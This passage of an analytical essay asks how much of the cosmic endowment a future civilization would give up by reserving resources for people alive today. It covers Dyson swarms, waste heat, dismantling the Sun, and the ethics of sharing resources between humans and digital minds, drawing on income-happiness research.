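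If there are no rivals, only long moratoria would lose a noticeable share of the endowment. A thousand-year ban on leaving the Solar System would lose about 2 × 10^-7 of the reachable galaxies. Ord puts the loss at 0.02 percent after a million years, 2 percent after 100 million and 20 percent after a billion. Waiting ten billion years would lose about 80 percent. A moratorium would also have to bind everyone throughout. Even if capacity took fifteen years to double rather than one, a group that broke a million-year ban early could outgrow all the others before they had time to respond.

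## Testing cases where the Solar System counts for more

A permanent moratorium on spreading beyond the Solar System would shrink the cosmic endowment from billions of galaxies to one star and its planets. Earth has about 4 × 10^-23 of the rock and metal in the middle estimate of the endowment, but half the mass of the Solar System's four rocky planets, so a promise that includes Earth would take a far larger share of what is available. Some things people want, such as real sunlight or land on Earth, stay scarce even if the civilization spreads.

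### If nobody ever leaves

Some researchers think people may have to stay in the Solar System. Harry (2026) argues in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* that any planet as habitable as Earth is probably too far away for a large population to reach. Elvis and Milligan (2019) treat the Solar System as closed for the foreseeable future in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*

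Energy would still be plentiful, because the lavish standard for everyone takes only one part in 45 billion of the Sun's output. That fraction is eighteen orders of magnitude larger than the standard's share of the middle total. Matter is scarcer than energy, and how much scarcer depends on which matter counts. The table uses 1.2 × 10^22 tonnes for the rocky planets, 2.7 × 10^24 for all the planets and 2 × 10^27 for the whole Solar System, including the Sun.

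| What the promise reserves | Tonnes | Compared with the rocky planets | Compared with all the planets | Compared with the whole Solar System |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homes at the lavish standard | 8.3 × 10^12 | 7 × 10^-10 | 3 × 10^-12 | 4 × 10^-15 |
| A private hectare each in a habitat | 1.3 × 10^15 | 10^-7 | 5 × 10^-10 | 7 × 10^-13 |
| The Moon left unmined | 7 × 10^19 | 0.6 percent | 3 × 10^-5 | 4 × 10^-8 |
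| Earth left as it is | 6 × 10^21 | Half | 0.2 percent | 3 × 10^-6 |
| A planet of Earth's mass each | 5 × 10^31 | 4 billion times too much | 19 million times too much | 25,000 times too much |

The rock column is the important one, because a civilization building habitats would run out of rock long before it ran out of sunlight. At 1,000 tonnes per person, the rocky planets would house about 1.2 × 10^19 people. At 34 kilowatts each, as in the Stanford design, those people would need only a thousandth of the Sun's output. Leaving Earth alone would halve the number of people, a loss of about 700 million homes for every person now alive. In this case, the claim that keeping the promise takes almost nothing is false.

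Builders would need less rock if they used ice for the radiation shield, which makes up about 93 percent of a habitat's mass. Uranus and Neptune are mostly ices and together weigh 16 times as much as the rocky planets. By Harry's figures, lifting a kilogram off Uranus takes 230 megajoules, compared with 63 for Earth, so lifting enough ice for a 1,000-tonne home would take about seven years of a one-megawatt allowance. With ice shields, builders would need only 79 tonnes of other material per person. They could leave Earth untouched and still house six times as many people as they could by taking Earth apart and using rock for everything.

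Elvis and Milligan propose that humanity use no more than one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable material while growth remains exponential, and leave the rest as wilderness. An economy that has used an eighth of its resources is three doublings from using them all. If the use of fresh material in space grew by 3.5 percent a year, humanity would reach the one-eighth limit in about 400 years and use up the rest in another 60. They chose this limit because it leaves enough time to stop, though they accept that others might reasonably choose a different one.

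Under this rule, the economy would give up seven eighths of its potential material, but this would hardly affect the promise to living people. An eighth of the asteroid belt alone weighs about 36,000 times as much as lavish homes for everyone. In a closed Solar System, compounding growth uses up the resources, and keeping a fixed promise adds almost nothing to that use.

### Leaving Earth its sunlight

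Any promise to people who stay on Earth has to include a gap in any Dyson swarm that would otherwise block their sunlight. A sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance has an area of at least 2.72 × 10^17 square kilometres, according to the *Dyson Sphere FAQ*. Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc of 1.3 × 10^8 square kilometres, so it receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky uses the more exact figure of 4.54 × 10^-10.

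If the Sun were a point, keeping Earth lit would use only the 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light that Earth receives. But the Sun is a disc, so collectors at Mercury's distance would have to leave about 1/70,000 of the sphere open, which would let through 30,000 times as much light as Earth receives. A second layer of collectors farther out could capture most of the excess and bring the loss back towards 4.5 × 10^-10.

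The gap also has to follow Earth around the Sun. A simpler rule would have every collector turn edge-on whenever it crosses a fixed band along Earth's orbit, with no need to track Earth. Builders couldn't leave the band empty, because every orbit around the Sun either crosses the plane of Earth's orbit twice or lies within it. If the Sun were a point, the band would need to be only as wide as Earth and would cover 4 × 10^-5 of the sphere. With the Sun's real size and collectors at Mercury's distance, it would cover about 0.7 percent. Timing the collectors to Earth's position therefore makes the gap about 500 times smaller.

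A forum post, *What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?*, mentions another option, redirecting sunlight to Earth. Mirrors or lamps could do this without any gap in the sphere, and would use little more than the light Earth now gets.

None of these arrangements deals with the swarm's own heat. Collectors radiate the energy they absorb as infrared, apart from whatever they send elsewhere as useful power. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, provide a simple formula for how much extra heat would warm a planet like Earth:

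warming = 288 × [(1 + 4Q ÷ (0.7 × 1,360))^(1/4) − 1]

The warming is in kelvin, which are the same size as degrees Celsius. 288 is Earth's average surface temperature in kelvin, Q is the extra heat in watts per square metre of Earth's surface, 1,360 is the strength of sunlight in watts per square metre, and 0.7 is the fraction of that sunlight Earth absorbs.

A complete swarm inside Earth's orbit that radiated evenly in all directions would give Earth as much infrared power as it now receives in sunlight. Averaged over the whole planet, that is 340 watts per square metre, and the formula gives a warming of about 70 K. If the swarm sent a third of its energy out of the Solar System as useful power, the warming would be about 50 K. These figures are rough because infrared absorbed high in the atmosphere warms the ground less than heat released at the surface. Even so, a gap in the swarm that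 let sunlight through would leave Earth uninhabitable unless the infrared reaching it were also reduced.

A swarm farther out would still warm Earth. *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) concludes that only a swarm outside Earth's orbit could keep solar cells cool enough to work and still allow life on Earth. But the cells would radiate heat inward, and a complete sphere would warm Earth by 140 K, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. Peters' compromise is a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would cover 22 percent of the sphere, as pv magazine reports, and convert 4 percent of the Sun's output to electricity while warming Earth by less than 3 K.

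If that is taken as a limit, keeping Earth habitable would mean giving up 96 percent of the Sun's power, about two billion times the power lost through the gap. For a civilization confined to the Solar System, the claim that only a tiny share is needed would then be false, even though the remaining 4 percent would still be nearly two billion times what the lavish standard needs.

But the 4 percent figure applies to one design, which uses silicon cells and is limited by the silicon available in the Solar System. Other designs could send their heat away from Earth. A flat radiator emits almost no heat edge-on, so radiators parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit would send most of their heat above and below it.

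A shade near Earth could also block the heat. Harry designed one to protect Earth when the Sun swells into a red giant. It is a disc 350,000 kilometres in radius, half a million kilometres from Earth, and would cover 70 degrees of sky. A swarm at Mercury's distance would fill only about 46 degrees, so the same shade, with a hole for sunlight, could hide nearly all of it. The shade's tether would weigh 6 × 10^18 kilograms, about 5 × 10^-7 of the mass of the rocky planets, and most of the tether's strength is for withstanding the red giant's wind.

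The tether would use carbyne, a form of carbon that nobody can yet make in bulk. Harry also warns that if his complete sunshade failed, Earth's biosphere would die within hours. Protecting Earth from a full swarm probably takes little material, but it needs maintenance for as long as the swarm lasts.

### A megawatt each on Earth

People who stay on Earth also heat it with the energy they use. At the lavish standard, 8.3 billion people would release 16 watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface. Present energy use adds about 0.04 watts, according to Balbi and Lingam, and human-made greenhouse gases trap about 2.7. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would trap roughly 4.

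| Power used on Earth per person | Heat per square metre of Earth | Warming by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 kW, as in the United States | 0.15 W | 0.04 K |
| 100 kW | 1.6 W | 0.5 K |
| 1 MW, the lavish standard | 16 W | 5 K |
| 10 MW | 160 W | 40 K |

The formula leaves out some feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, so the real warming would probably be greater. Balbi and Lingam compared it with climate simulations of waste heat in the United States and western Europe, which gave 20 to 50 percent more warming. If 16 watts per square metre had the same effect as that much greenhouse trapping, and each doubling of carbon dioxide warmed the planet by about 3 K, the warming would be about 12 K.

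Some research suggests that rapid warming of about 6 K might be enough to collapse global biodiversity, and that 12 K could make large areas too hot for humans. The lavish standard would warm Earth by around 6 K and might warm it by as much as 12 K. At ten megawatts per person, Earth would be close to losing its water, which is expected to happen at about 42 K of warming.

Shulman's estimate that Earth could sustain energy use equal to 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches it looks too high for energy brought in from space or released by nuclear reactors, because by the formula that much extra heat would warm the planet by about 5 to 10 K.

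Using sunlight that already falls on Earth is better in principle, because most of it would have become heat anyway. The only extra heat comes from light that the ground or clouds would otherwise have reflected. In Balbi and Lingam's model, this extra heat equals 30 percent of the power for perfect panels, or about 5 watts per square metre at the lavish standard, which would warm Earth by about 1.5 K.

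Real panels lose much of that advantage. If they turned a third of the light into electricity, supplying a megawatt per person would take about 14 percent of Earth's surface, or about half of all the land, even if clouds and air blocked nothing. The panels would have to collect three times as much energy in light as they supplied in electricity, so in the model they would add nearly as much heat as importing the power would.

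A shade could offset the heat by blocking about 7 percent of Earth's sunlight, though crops would lose that light too. It is simpler to move energy use off the planet, since most of the megawatt would run artificial minds and machines, which can work in orbit and send back their results. If people used nine tenths of their allowance in orbit and one tenth on Earth, the warming would be about 0.5 K, and each person would still use about eleven times as much energy on Earth as an American does now. Waste heat hardly changes the promise's share of the Sun's output, but it limits where people can use their allowance.

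The allowance also can't grow much. If energy use on Earth grew at 2 percent a year, about its average rate since 1800, it would reach 16 watts per square metre in about 300 years.

### Taking the Sun apart

A swarm uses the Sun's light but not its mass. In 2025, some people who write about advanced AI argued that a civilization would want the mass too. The Sun contains nearly all the matter within four light years. In theory, a computer's total energy limits how many calculations it can do per second, and nearly all of that energy is in its mass. A civilization that wanted as much computation as possible would therefore want to turn the Sun into machines, or into fuel for them.

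According to the argument, most of the Sun would be used up under almost any government. Competing powers would each have to take what they could before the others did. A single coordinated power would not face that pressure, but it would still want the computing power, and it could convert the machines into something else later. Supporters regard 10,000 years as a cautious estimate of how long this would take.

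The engineering makes that schedule doubtful. Pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity takes about 6 × 10^41 joules. The Sun's internal heat could supply half, and the other half equals the Sun's output over about 25 million years at its present power. Supplying that half in 10,000 years would take about 2,500 times the Sun's present power. Fusing a few ten-thousandths of the Sun's mass would release enough energy, but the heat would be hard to dispose of. If one percent of that power escaped evenly in all directions, Earth would receive 25 times its present sunlight.

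This also means that a quick departure doesn't require dismantling the Sun. Launching probes to other galaxies takes hours to months of sunlight, far less time than dismantling the whole Sun. Opponents point out that a civilization in a hurry could dismantle other stars, or take 0.1 percent of the Sun and leave everyone on Earth unaffected. That much material would have about 170 times the mass of the rocky planets, though nearly all of it would be hydrogen and helium.

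For a civilization that can reach other stars, leaving the Sun alone gives up about 10^-11 of the Milky Way's stellar mass and about 10^-19 of the middle total. The loss is negligible as a share, though someone who counts lives may find it large in absolute terms. Even a two-year delay to the first probes would put about six galaxies out of reach. At Ord's average of 50 billion stars per galaxy, that is 300 billion stars, or about 36 for each living person. Supporters of dismantling ask whether the wish for a real Sun is worth that much when a copy would look the same. Opponents answer that nobody is using those galaxies and nobody could reach them for billions of years.

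If nobody ever leaves the Solar System, keeping the Sun means reserving 99.9 percent of the system's matter. Feeding that matter to a black hole would yield about 170 times the energy the Sun will give off as light in the next five billion years, if the technology to do so could be built. A permanent ban on using the Sun's mass would then deny the civilization nearly everything it could ever have, which makes this the clearest case in which keeping the promise takes a large share of the available resources.

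A temporary ban gives up much less. The Sun turns less than a hundredth of one percent of its mass into light in a billion years, so the civilization could leave it alone for that long and still have nearly all of it. The deadline comes when the Sun becomes a red giant and sheds its outer layers. In Harry's simulation, this leaves a white dwarf with 54 percent of the Sun's present mass, and the rest drifts away unless somebody collects it. The living people covered by the promise could therefore have a real Sun for a very long time before anyone had to choose between keeping it and using it.

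The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, which is also a problem for people who want the Sun left as it is. One remedy is to remove gas from the Sun gradually so that it burns more slowly. Scoggins and Kipping (2022), in *Lazarus Stars*, calculated that removing about 2 × 10^19 kilograms a year, roughly 2 percent of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, would keep the sunlight on Earth constant and extend the Sun's steady hydrogen burning by 6 to 10 billion years. Lifting the gas into a close orbit would take about 0.03 percent of the Sun's power, and blowing it out of the Solar System as a stronger solar wind would take about 3 percent.

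Harry found a smaller gain than Scoggins and Kipping. In his simulation, removing 5 × 10^19 kilograms a year from the Sun extended its steady burning by only 0.4 billion years, although Earth stayed in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7. The results may differ because Scoggins and Kipping estimated the lightened Sun's behaviour from stars that began with less mass. As they acknowledge, an old star that has lost its outer layers has a core richer in heavier elements than a naturally lighter star of the same age.

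Lifting gas from the Sun would also ease the shortage of rock. In Harry's simulation, builders remove 13 percent of the Sun's mass over about five billion years. If one percent of that gas is elements heavier than helium, those elements would have more than 200 times the combined mass of the rocky planets. The builders would collect as much rock and metal as Earth contains every 12 million years. A civilization that removed mass to protect Earth would have little reason to mine the planet.

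People who preferred to use the whole Sun could give Earth an artificial sun. Harry describes fusion reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere, which would beam power to lasers that reproduce natural sunlight. Earth would need 173,000 terawatts, and the helium and hydrogen in the giant planets could supply this for 9.1 × 10^15 years. The reservation would then need no star, but it would take 3.8 × 10^26 kilograms of fuel, about a seventh of the mass of all the planets.

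Earth's orbit need not change either. Scoggins and Kipping explain that the Sun's pull on Earth stays the same if its mass remains inside the orbit and evenly spread. If builders slowly ejected two thirds of the mass instead, Earth would drift out to three times its present distance. Someone who values the Sun because it is natural would reject even an exact copy, and resource estimates cannot settle that disagreement.

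### Places that exist only once

Land on Earth is the clearest example of something the rest of the universe can't supply. Dividing it equally would give each living person 1.8 hectares, including deserts and Antarctica. Giving everyone a private hectare would take a ten-millionth of the mass of the rocky planets if people accepted space habitats, but 56 percent of Earth's land if they insisted on a hectare on Earth. Elvis and Milligan leave open whether the one-eighth rule should apply to Earth's land. If people did apply it there, everyone would have about 2,200 square metres for homes, farms and everything else.

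The share of cosmic matter is the wrong measure for goods like land on Earth. A civilization with a billion galaxies would still have only one Earth, and reserving its surface for people alive today would take all of it. How much others would lose depends on who else wants the land. Most digital minds might be content with a detailed copy, but the descendants of people alive today probably would not, and if the land were guaranteed to one generation, those descendants would have only what their ancestors passed on.

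A civilization also cannot keep the surface and mine the rest, because the interior's gravity holds the air and oceans in place and the interior supplies the 47 terawatts of heat that drive the movement of the continents. Harry regards that movement as important to life because it recycles essential elements. The reservation for an unspoiled Earth therefore has to include the core.

Many people can share a unique place by taking turns visiting it. Elvis and Milligan borrow their idea of wilderness from a 1964 American law, which describes it as land that people visit but do not stay on. They discuss proposed parks on Mars, where visitors would keep to set routes, sterilize their suits and leave no waste. If a historic site on Earth could take 10,000 visitors a day, giving every living person one day there would take about 2,300 years. With present lifespans, most people would die before their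 turn, but people who lived for a million years could each go more than 400 times. Promising everyone access therefore requires far fewer such places than promising everyone ownership, and it leaves room for people born later.

### Paying more for what is close

Nearby resources may also be worth more because people can use them sooner. If capacity doubles every T years, an owner would trade a tonne available in t years for only 2^(−t/T) of a tonne available now. If capacity doubled every year, matter at the nearest star, 4.25 light years away, would be worth at most a nineteenth as much as matter here. With a doubling time of fifteen years, it would be worth about 80 percent as much, but matter 1,000 light years away would be worth only 10^-20 as much.

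Under this weighting, the cosmic endowment loses most of its value. At the density of stars near the Sun, about 0.004 per cubic light year, everything that light could reach would be worth about as much as 1,000 stars available immediately if capacity doubled every fifteen years. If it doubled every year, everything beyond the Solar System would be worth less than one such star.

Even so, valuing nearby matter more highly can't raise the lavish standard's share much above 2 × 10^-11, its share of the Sun's output, because the total still includes the Sun. The exception is material that builders could use immediately, which the delay formula already covers. Nearby matter also can't stay so much more valuable. Once a swarm has captured most of the Sun's light, capacity can grow only as fast as ships reach new stars, and the value of distant matter rises towards that of nearby matter.

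## Turning a share of resources into a share of value

Weighting matter by distance makes nearer tonnes worth more because people can use them sooner. Moral views also differ on how much good an extra tonne does, wherever it is. The amount of good an extra tonne does determines whether a civilization that reserves 10^-29 of the cosmic endowment (the resource share) also gives up 10^-29 of the good it could have done (the value share).

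### When the two shares match

They match if value rises in proportion to resources, so that the billionth galaxy does as much good as the first. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, usually reasons this way. Reserving 10^-20 of the endowment then loses at most 10^-20 of the value. The loss is a little smaller because the people living on the reservation have good lives too:

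value share = resource share × (1 − good done per joule by the reservation ÷ good done per joule by the best alternative)

In Shulman and Bostrom's example, one human uses as much energy as 120 digital minds. If a year of either life counts the same, the human does 1/120 as much good per joule, so the share of value given up by supporting humans is 99.2 percent of the share of resources they use. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, expect the best uses of resources to do far more good per unit than almost any others, which could bring the two shares even closer.

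The efficiency of super-beneficiaries does not affect the value share. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which a digital mind might be better than a human at turning resources into well-being. For example, it might never tire of a pleasure, or it might have a preference so easy to satisfy that the existence of fourteen stars would be enough. If such beings produced a million times more good from each joule, the reservation would lose a million times more good, but the total would also be a million times larger.

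On a proportional view, any delay to expansion also loses the same share of value as it does of galaxies.

### Levelling off, thresholds and flaws

If extra resources do less and less good, the value share is smaller than the resource share, because the reserved resources are the ones that would have added the least value. Suppose value rises with the logarithm of starlight, counting from the output of one Sun. The middle total is 1.6 × 10^18 Suns, which has a natural logarithm of 41.9. Reserving 0.01 percent of the starlight, or 100 millionths, lowers the logarithm by 0.0001, which is about 2 millionths of the value. If extra resources did more and more good, the value share would be larger than the resource share, but not by much. For example, it would be about twice as large if value rose as the square of resources.

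Some views that put a ceiling on value still imply that value is nearly proportional to resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, which probably extends far beyond what anyone can observe and may contain many other civilizations. Anything Earth's descendants do would then cover only a very short stretch of the curve relating value to resources, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Value levels off in practice only if the ceiling applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough to reach.

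The share of value lost could exceed the share of resources reserved if a project has a threshold. A project that needs the entire endowment fails if any of it is reserved. But if nobody knows how much the project needs, and every amount up to the total is equally likely, reserving 10^-20 of the endowment has a 10^-20 chance of making the project fail. The expected share of value lost is still equal to the share of resources reserved.

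Critical-level views in population ethics also apply a threshold to each life. On these views, a life adds value only if its well-being exceeds some positive level, and a life below that level subtracts value. Someone who holds such a view might worry that promising everyone 485 watts would leave some lives below the threshold. Raising the promise to a megawatt per person would probably remove the worry, and it would take a negligible share of a settled galaxy's resources.

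A share of resources can account for a much larger share of value if a small amount of something bad spoils a large amount of good. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe views that add up goods and bads separately, with a limit on each. Suppose a happy civilization around one star reaches half the upper limit, and an equal amount of misery reaches half the lower one. A civilization filling 10^21 stars would then lose about half its achievable value if one star system's resources went to misery.

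On that view, what people do with their reservation matters more than its size. If the promise gave them the whole Solar System and they filled it with something like today's factory farms, the loss could be half of all value, even though the reservation took only 10^-20 of the starlight. The lavish standard uses only a tiny part of the Sun's output, so it leaves much less room for such a disaster.

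Breaking the promise could also lose a larger share of the future's value than the share of resources needed to keep the promise. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If one factor were how the civilization treated the people already alive, and breaking the promise cut that factor from 1 to 0.5, the future would lose half its value.

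### Counting only people who exist

Some philosophers deny that creating happy people does good. Shulman and Bostrom quote Jan Narveson's slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." On the strict version of this view, using empty galaxies for new beings has no value in itself. The reservation therefore deprives no one who counts morally, and the only question is whether it gives living people enough.

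Shulman and Bostrom reject the strict version because it gives no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that this objection conflates two claims. The first is that an action can be good only if it makes some particular person better off, and the climate example counts against it. The second is that adding happy people is neutral, which someone could believe while still caring about harm to whoever will exist. That seems right, so the climate example doesn't refute the second claim, which is the one that matters here.

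A milder version gives existing people extra weight but still counts everyone else. On this view, the loss from the reservation is somewhere between nothing and the resource share. But the view doesn't favour humans permanently, because digital minds will also be existing people once they are made.

### Three ways to divide everything

If living people matter even partly for their own sake, it is necessary to know how much they gain from a larger share. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

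- (A) Humans get 100 percent of resources.
- (B) Super-beneficiaries get 100 percent.
- (C) Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent.

For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99 percent as good as B. From an ordinary human perspective, they suggest, C may be more than 90 percent as good as A. Both sides would then do well to accept C rather than gamble between A and B.

The utilitarian half follows from proportionality. The human half needs an argument, and the only reason *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* gives is that digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that a large economy doesn't by itself make the last 99.99 percent of it nearly useless to humans. The post's guess is that the missing premise is diminishing marginal utility, which means that each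 extra unit helps a rich person less than a poor one. Whether the claim is true depends on how fast marginal utility diminishes.

### Testing the 90 percent claim

The first measure of value is logarithmic, as Drexler's was. A person's benefit is the number of factors of ten by which their power exceeds 10 kilowatts, roughly what an American uses now. A person with 10 kilowatts scores 0, one with 100 kilowatts scores 1, and one at the lavish standard scores 2. The table applies this measure to policies A and C for three sizes of endowment. The last size uses Bostrom's count of the stars that probes could reach at 99 percent of light speed, and treats every star as equivalent to the Sun.

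| Step | The Sun's output | The Milky Way | 2 × 10^20 stars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total power | 3.8 × 10^26 W | 4 × 10^37 W | 7.6 × 10^46 W |
| Power per living person under A | 4.6 × 10^16 W | 4.8 × 10^27 W | 9.2 × 10^36 W |
| Factors of ten above 10 kW under A | 12.7 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Factors of ten above 10 kW under C | 8.7 | 19.7 | 29.0 |
| Benefit of C as a share of A | 68 percent | 83 percent | 88 percent |

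Cutting the human share to 0.01 percent always lowers the score by 4, one point for each factor of ten, so C provides 1 − 4/N of the benefit, where N is the score under A. For C to provide 90 percent, N would have to be 40, which would take about 20 million times the starlight that Ord estimates is within reach at light speed. Lowering the baseline to the 100 watts a human body uses raises C's share of the benefit only from 88 to 89 percent.

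If value grows with the logarithm of resources, the claim narrowly fails for a civilization that spreads between galaxies and clearly fails for one that stays around the Sun. The narrow failure isn't serious, because Shulman and Bostrom wrote only that C "may" be that good. The failure also depends on giving a life at 10 kilowatts a score of zero, although such a life is well worth having. If having that life were worth as much as seven tenfold increases in resources, C would reach 90 percent with 2 × 10^20 stars. With the Sun alone, that life would have to be worth 27 such increases.

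Other curves give very different answers. Under C, each person would have 4.6 × 10^12 watts of the Sun's output. If benefit levels off as power ÷ (power + 10 kW), so that 10 kilowatts provides half of the maximum, each person would fall short of the maximum by about two parts in a billion. But if benefit rose with the square root of resources, C would be 1 percent as good as A, however large the endowment. The next table uses 2 × 10^20 stars and extends the comparison to smaller shares.

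| Share for living people | Benefit levels off | Logarithm | Square root |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 percent | Nearly 100 percent | 88 percent | 1 percent |
| 10^-10 | Nearly 100 percent | 70 percent | 0.001 percent |
| 10^-20 | Nearly 100 percent | 39 percent | 10^-10 |
| Lavish standard, 10^-31 | 99 percent | 6 percent | 3 × 10^-16 |

If a person's benefit grows with the logarithm of their resources, the lavish standard would therefore be disappointing compared with what the civilization could provide. To get most of the possible benefit, they would need a share many orders of magnitude larger, though still tiny.

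Some wants never level off, and the desire to run a digital mind faster seems to be one of them. But Shulman and Bostrom expect further speed to take more and more resources as hardware nears its limits. A person running at a million times human speed would use only about 20 megawatts, and policy C would provide more than 200,000 times that from the Sun alone.

Lifespan is a harder case. With the middle total and black-hole power, everyone could live at the lavish standard for about 3 × 10^41 years under A and 3 × 10^37 years under C. If every extra year counts as much as the one before, C is 0.01 percent as good as A. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives other examples of wants that no small share would satisfy, such as having thousands of blissful copies of oneself or owning galaxies as a collector owns coins.

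### Income and happiness

The best evidence on how fast benefits diminish comes from surveys of income and happiness. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup poll of Americans. The poll asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had felt happy or worried for much of the previous day. Average happiness rose with income up to somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year, then levelled off.

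Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found that average happiness rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, and just as steeply above $80,000 as below it. He asked 33,391 employed American adults, through their phones, about their mood at that moment, usually three times a day for weeks. They answered on a sliding scale from "very bad" to "very good".

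The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, suspected that the plateau applied only to an unhappy minority. They ranked people by happiness within each income band and tracked several points in the ranking rather than the average. At each point, they measured how steeply happiness rose with income below and above $100,000, about where the old plateau would begin after adjusting for inflation.

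At the 15th percentile, where 15 percent of people are less happy, the slope fell from 1.90 to 0.34, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Median happiness kept rising at about the same rate. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. Killingsworth and colleagues concluded that the Gallup questions could identify unhappy people but couldn't separate happy people from very happy ones, because so many people with high incomes had given the best possible answers.

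The overall effect of income on happiness is small. The correlation between average happiness and the logarithm of income was 0.09, and median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. In the 2010 data, a fourfold difference in income mattered about as much as whether it was the weekend, and less than a third as much as having a headache.

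These studies compare different people at different incomes, so they don't establish what would happen if someone's income changed. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, point out that the joint analysis didn't adjust for other differences between people, such as health or education. They also object to its claim that money relieves the suffering of "the unhappy group" only up to $100,000. That group is defined by the 15th percentile, a position in a ranking that different people may occupy at different incomes. Money solves some people's problems but not others', so extra income would probably change who was in the group. This criticism is convincing, and it leaves the logarithmic pattern as a description of the data.

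Later studies disagree about whether there is a plateau. In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth compared 33,269 Americans with two wealthy groups from earlier research, one of millionaires and one from the Forbes 400 list of the richest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, low earners averaged just above 4 on a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, and the wealthy groups close to 6. The gap between the wealthy and middle earners was nearly three times as large as the gap between middle and low earners. However, one of the wealthy groups had only 49 members, and nobody asked either group how they felt from moment to moment.

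*Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* (Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) used more than a million survey responses from Germany, Britain and the United States, and algorithms that could fit a curve of any shape. Life satisfaction rose with the logarithm of household income over much of the range, but stopped rising at about £40,000 in Britain and €50,000 in Germany, after adjusting for household size. The American data showed no plateau, but they grouped together all incomes above $100,000, which could have hidden one.

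Comparisons between countries may also overstate the benefit of making everyone richer. If people care about their income relative to others', richer people will be happier than poorer ones at any moment, but raising everyone's income together will add less happiness. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) reviews half a century of argument about this. Many studies find that life satisfaction rises with national income, but a study of ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018 found no significant long-run link. Positive feelings have shown a weaker link to national income than life satisfaction has, and Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that yes-or-no survey questions fail to capture part of that link.

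Policy A would make all humans richer together, so if people judge their income against other people's, it may help them less than the logarithm predicts. But Policy C would leave humans with one part in 10,000 of the wealth around them, and they might mind that a great deal if they compared themselves with super-beneficiaries.

### Extending the line by thirty orders of magnitude

Using this research to judge policy C means extending it far beyond the data. The range from $15,000 to $250,000 is a factor of 17, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, while the logarithmic test covers between 13 and 33 orders of magnitude. Data are thin even at the top of the ordinary range. *The Happiness of Millionaires* notes that only 0.67 percent of the people in one large German survey had incomes over $120,000.

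The phone data can't support a logarithm that continues for 33 factors of ten, because people would reach the top of the happiness scale first. Happiness rises five points over 1.2 factors of ten, or about 4 points per factor. The 15th percentile is already near the middle of the scale, so the median person has less than 50 points left to gain and, at that rate, would reach the top after 12 factors at most. With 2 × 10^20 stars, both A and C would take people past that point, so they would be equally good.

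This supports Shulman and Bostrom's claim only if the top of the scale is a real limit on well-being. The survey's designers chose to end the scale at "very good", and people can only rate feelings against what they know. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. They also suspect that minds unlike ours could have much better experiences than any human has had. If future technology could give living people such experiences, more resources might keep improving their lives well past "very good".

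If the personal wants of the very rich levelled off early, we might expect them to give away most of the money they couldn't use. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of those earnings. They may be keeping the rest for their families or to stay in control of their companies. Still, this low rate of giving counts against assuming that humans would be indifferent between C and A.

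### Small fractions of very large numbers

A total utilitarian can object that even a small share of resources could support a vast number of other lives. The power for the lavish standard could run 4 × 10^14 digital minds at once, at 20 watts each. The humans' share under C would be much larger. By Bostrom's 2003 estimate of 10^25 simulated people per star, 0.01 percent of 2 × 10^20 stars could support 2 × 10^41 simulated people. The same objection applies to the lives lost through delay.

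The loss still matters even though it is a tiny fraction of the total, just as letting ten patients die matters even if the hospital treats a million others. But the fraction does determine how much the chance of reaching the endowment must rise to justify the loss. If the civilization has a 50 percent chance of reaching it, policy C makes up for its loss to a total utilitarian by raising that chance to just over 50.005 percent. The lavish standard, if it delayed nothing, would need to raise it by less than one part in 10^28. Someone who counts every possible life should care more about that chance than anyone else does, because by their count more lives depend on it.

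This reply works only while there is still a risk to reduce. Once super-beneficiaries exist and the future is safe, Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a simple utilitarian should transfer everything to them and let humanity perish if humans are no longer useful. Many ethical views reject this. Rights-based theories often treat giving away your own possessions as generous but not required, and taking other people's as wrong. On those theories, the number of lives the reserved resources could support doesn't settle whether anyone may take them.

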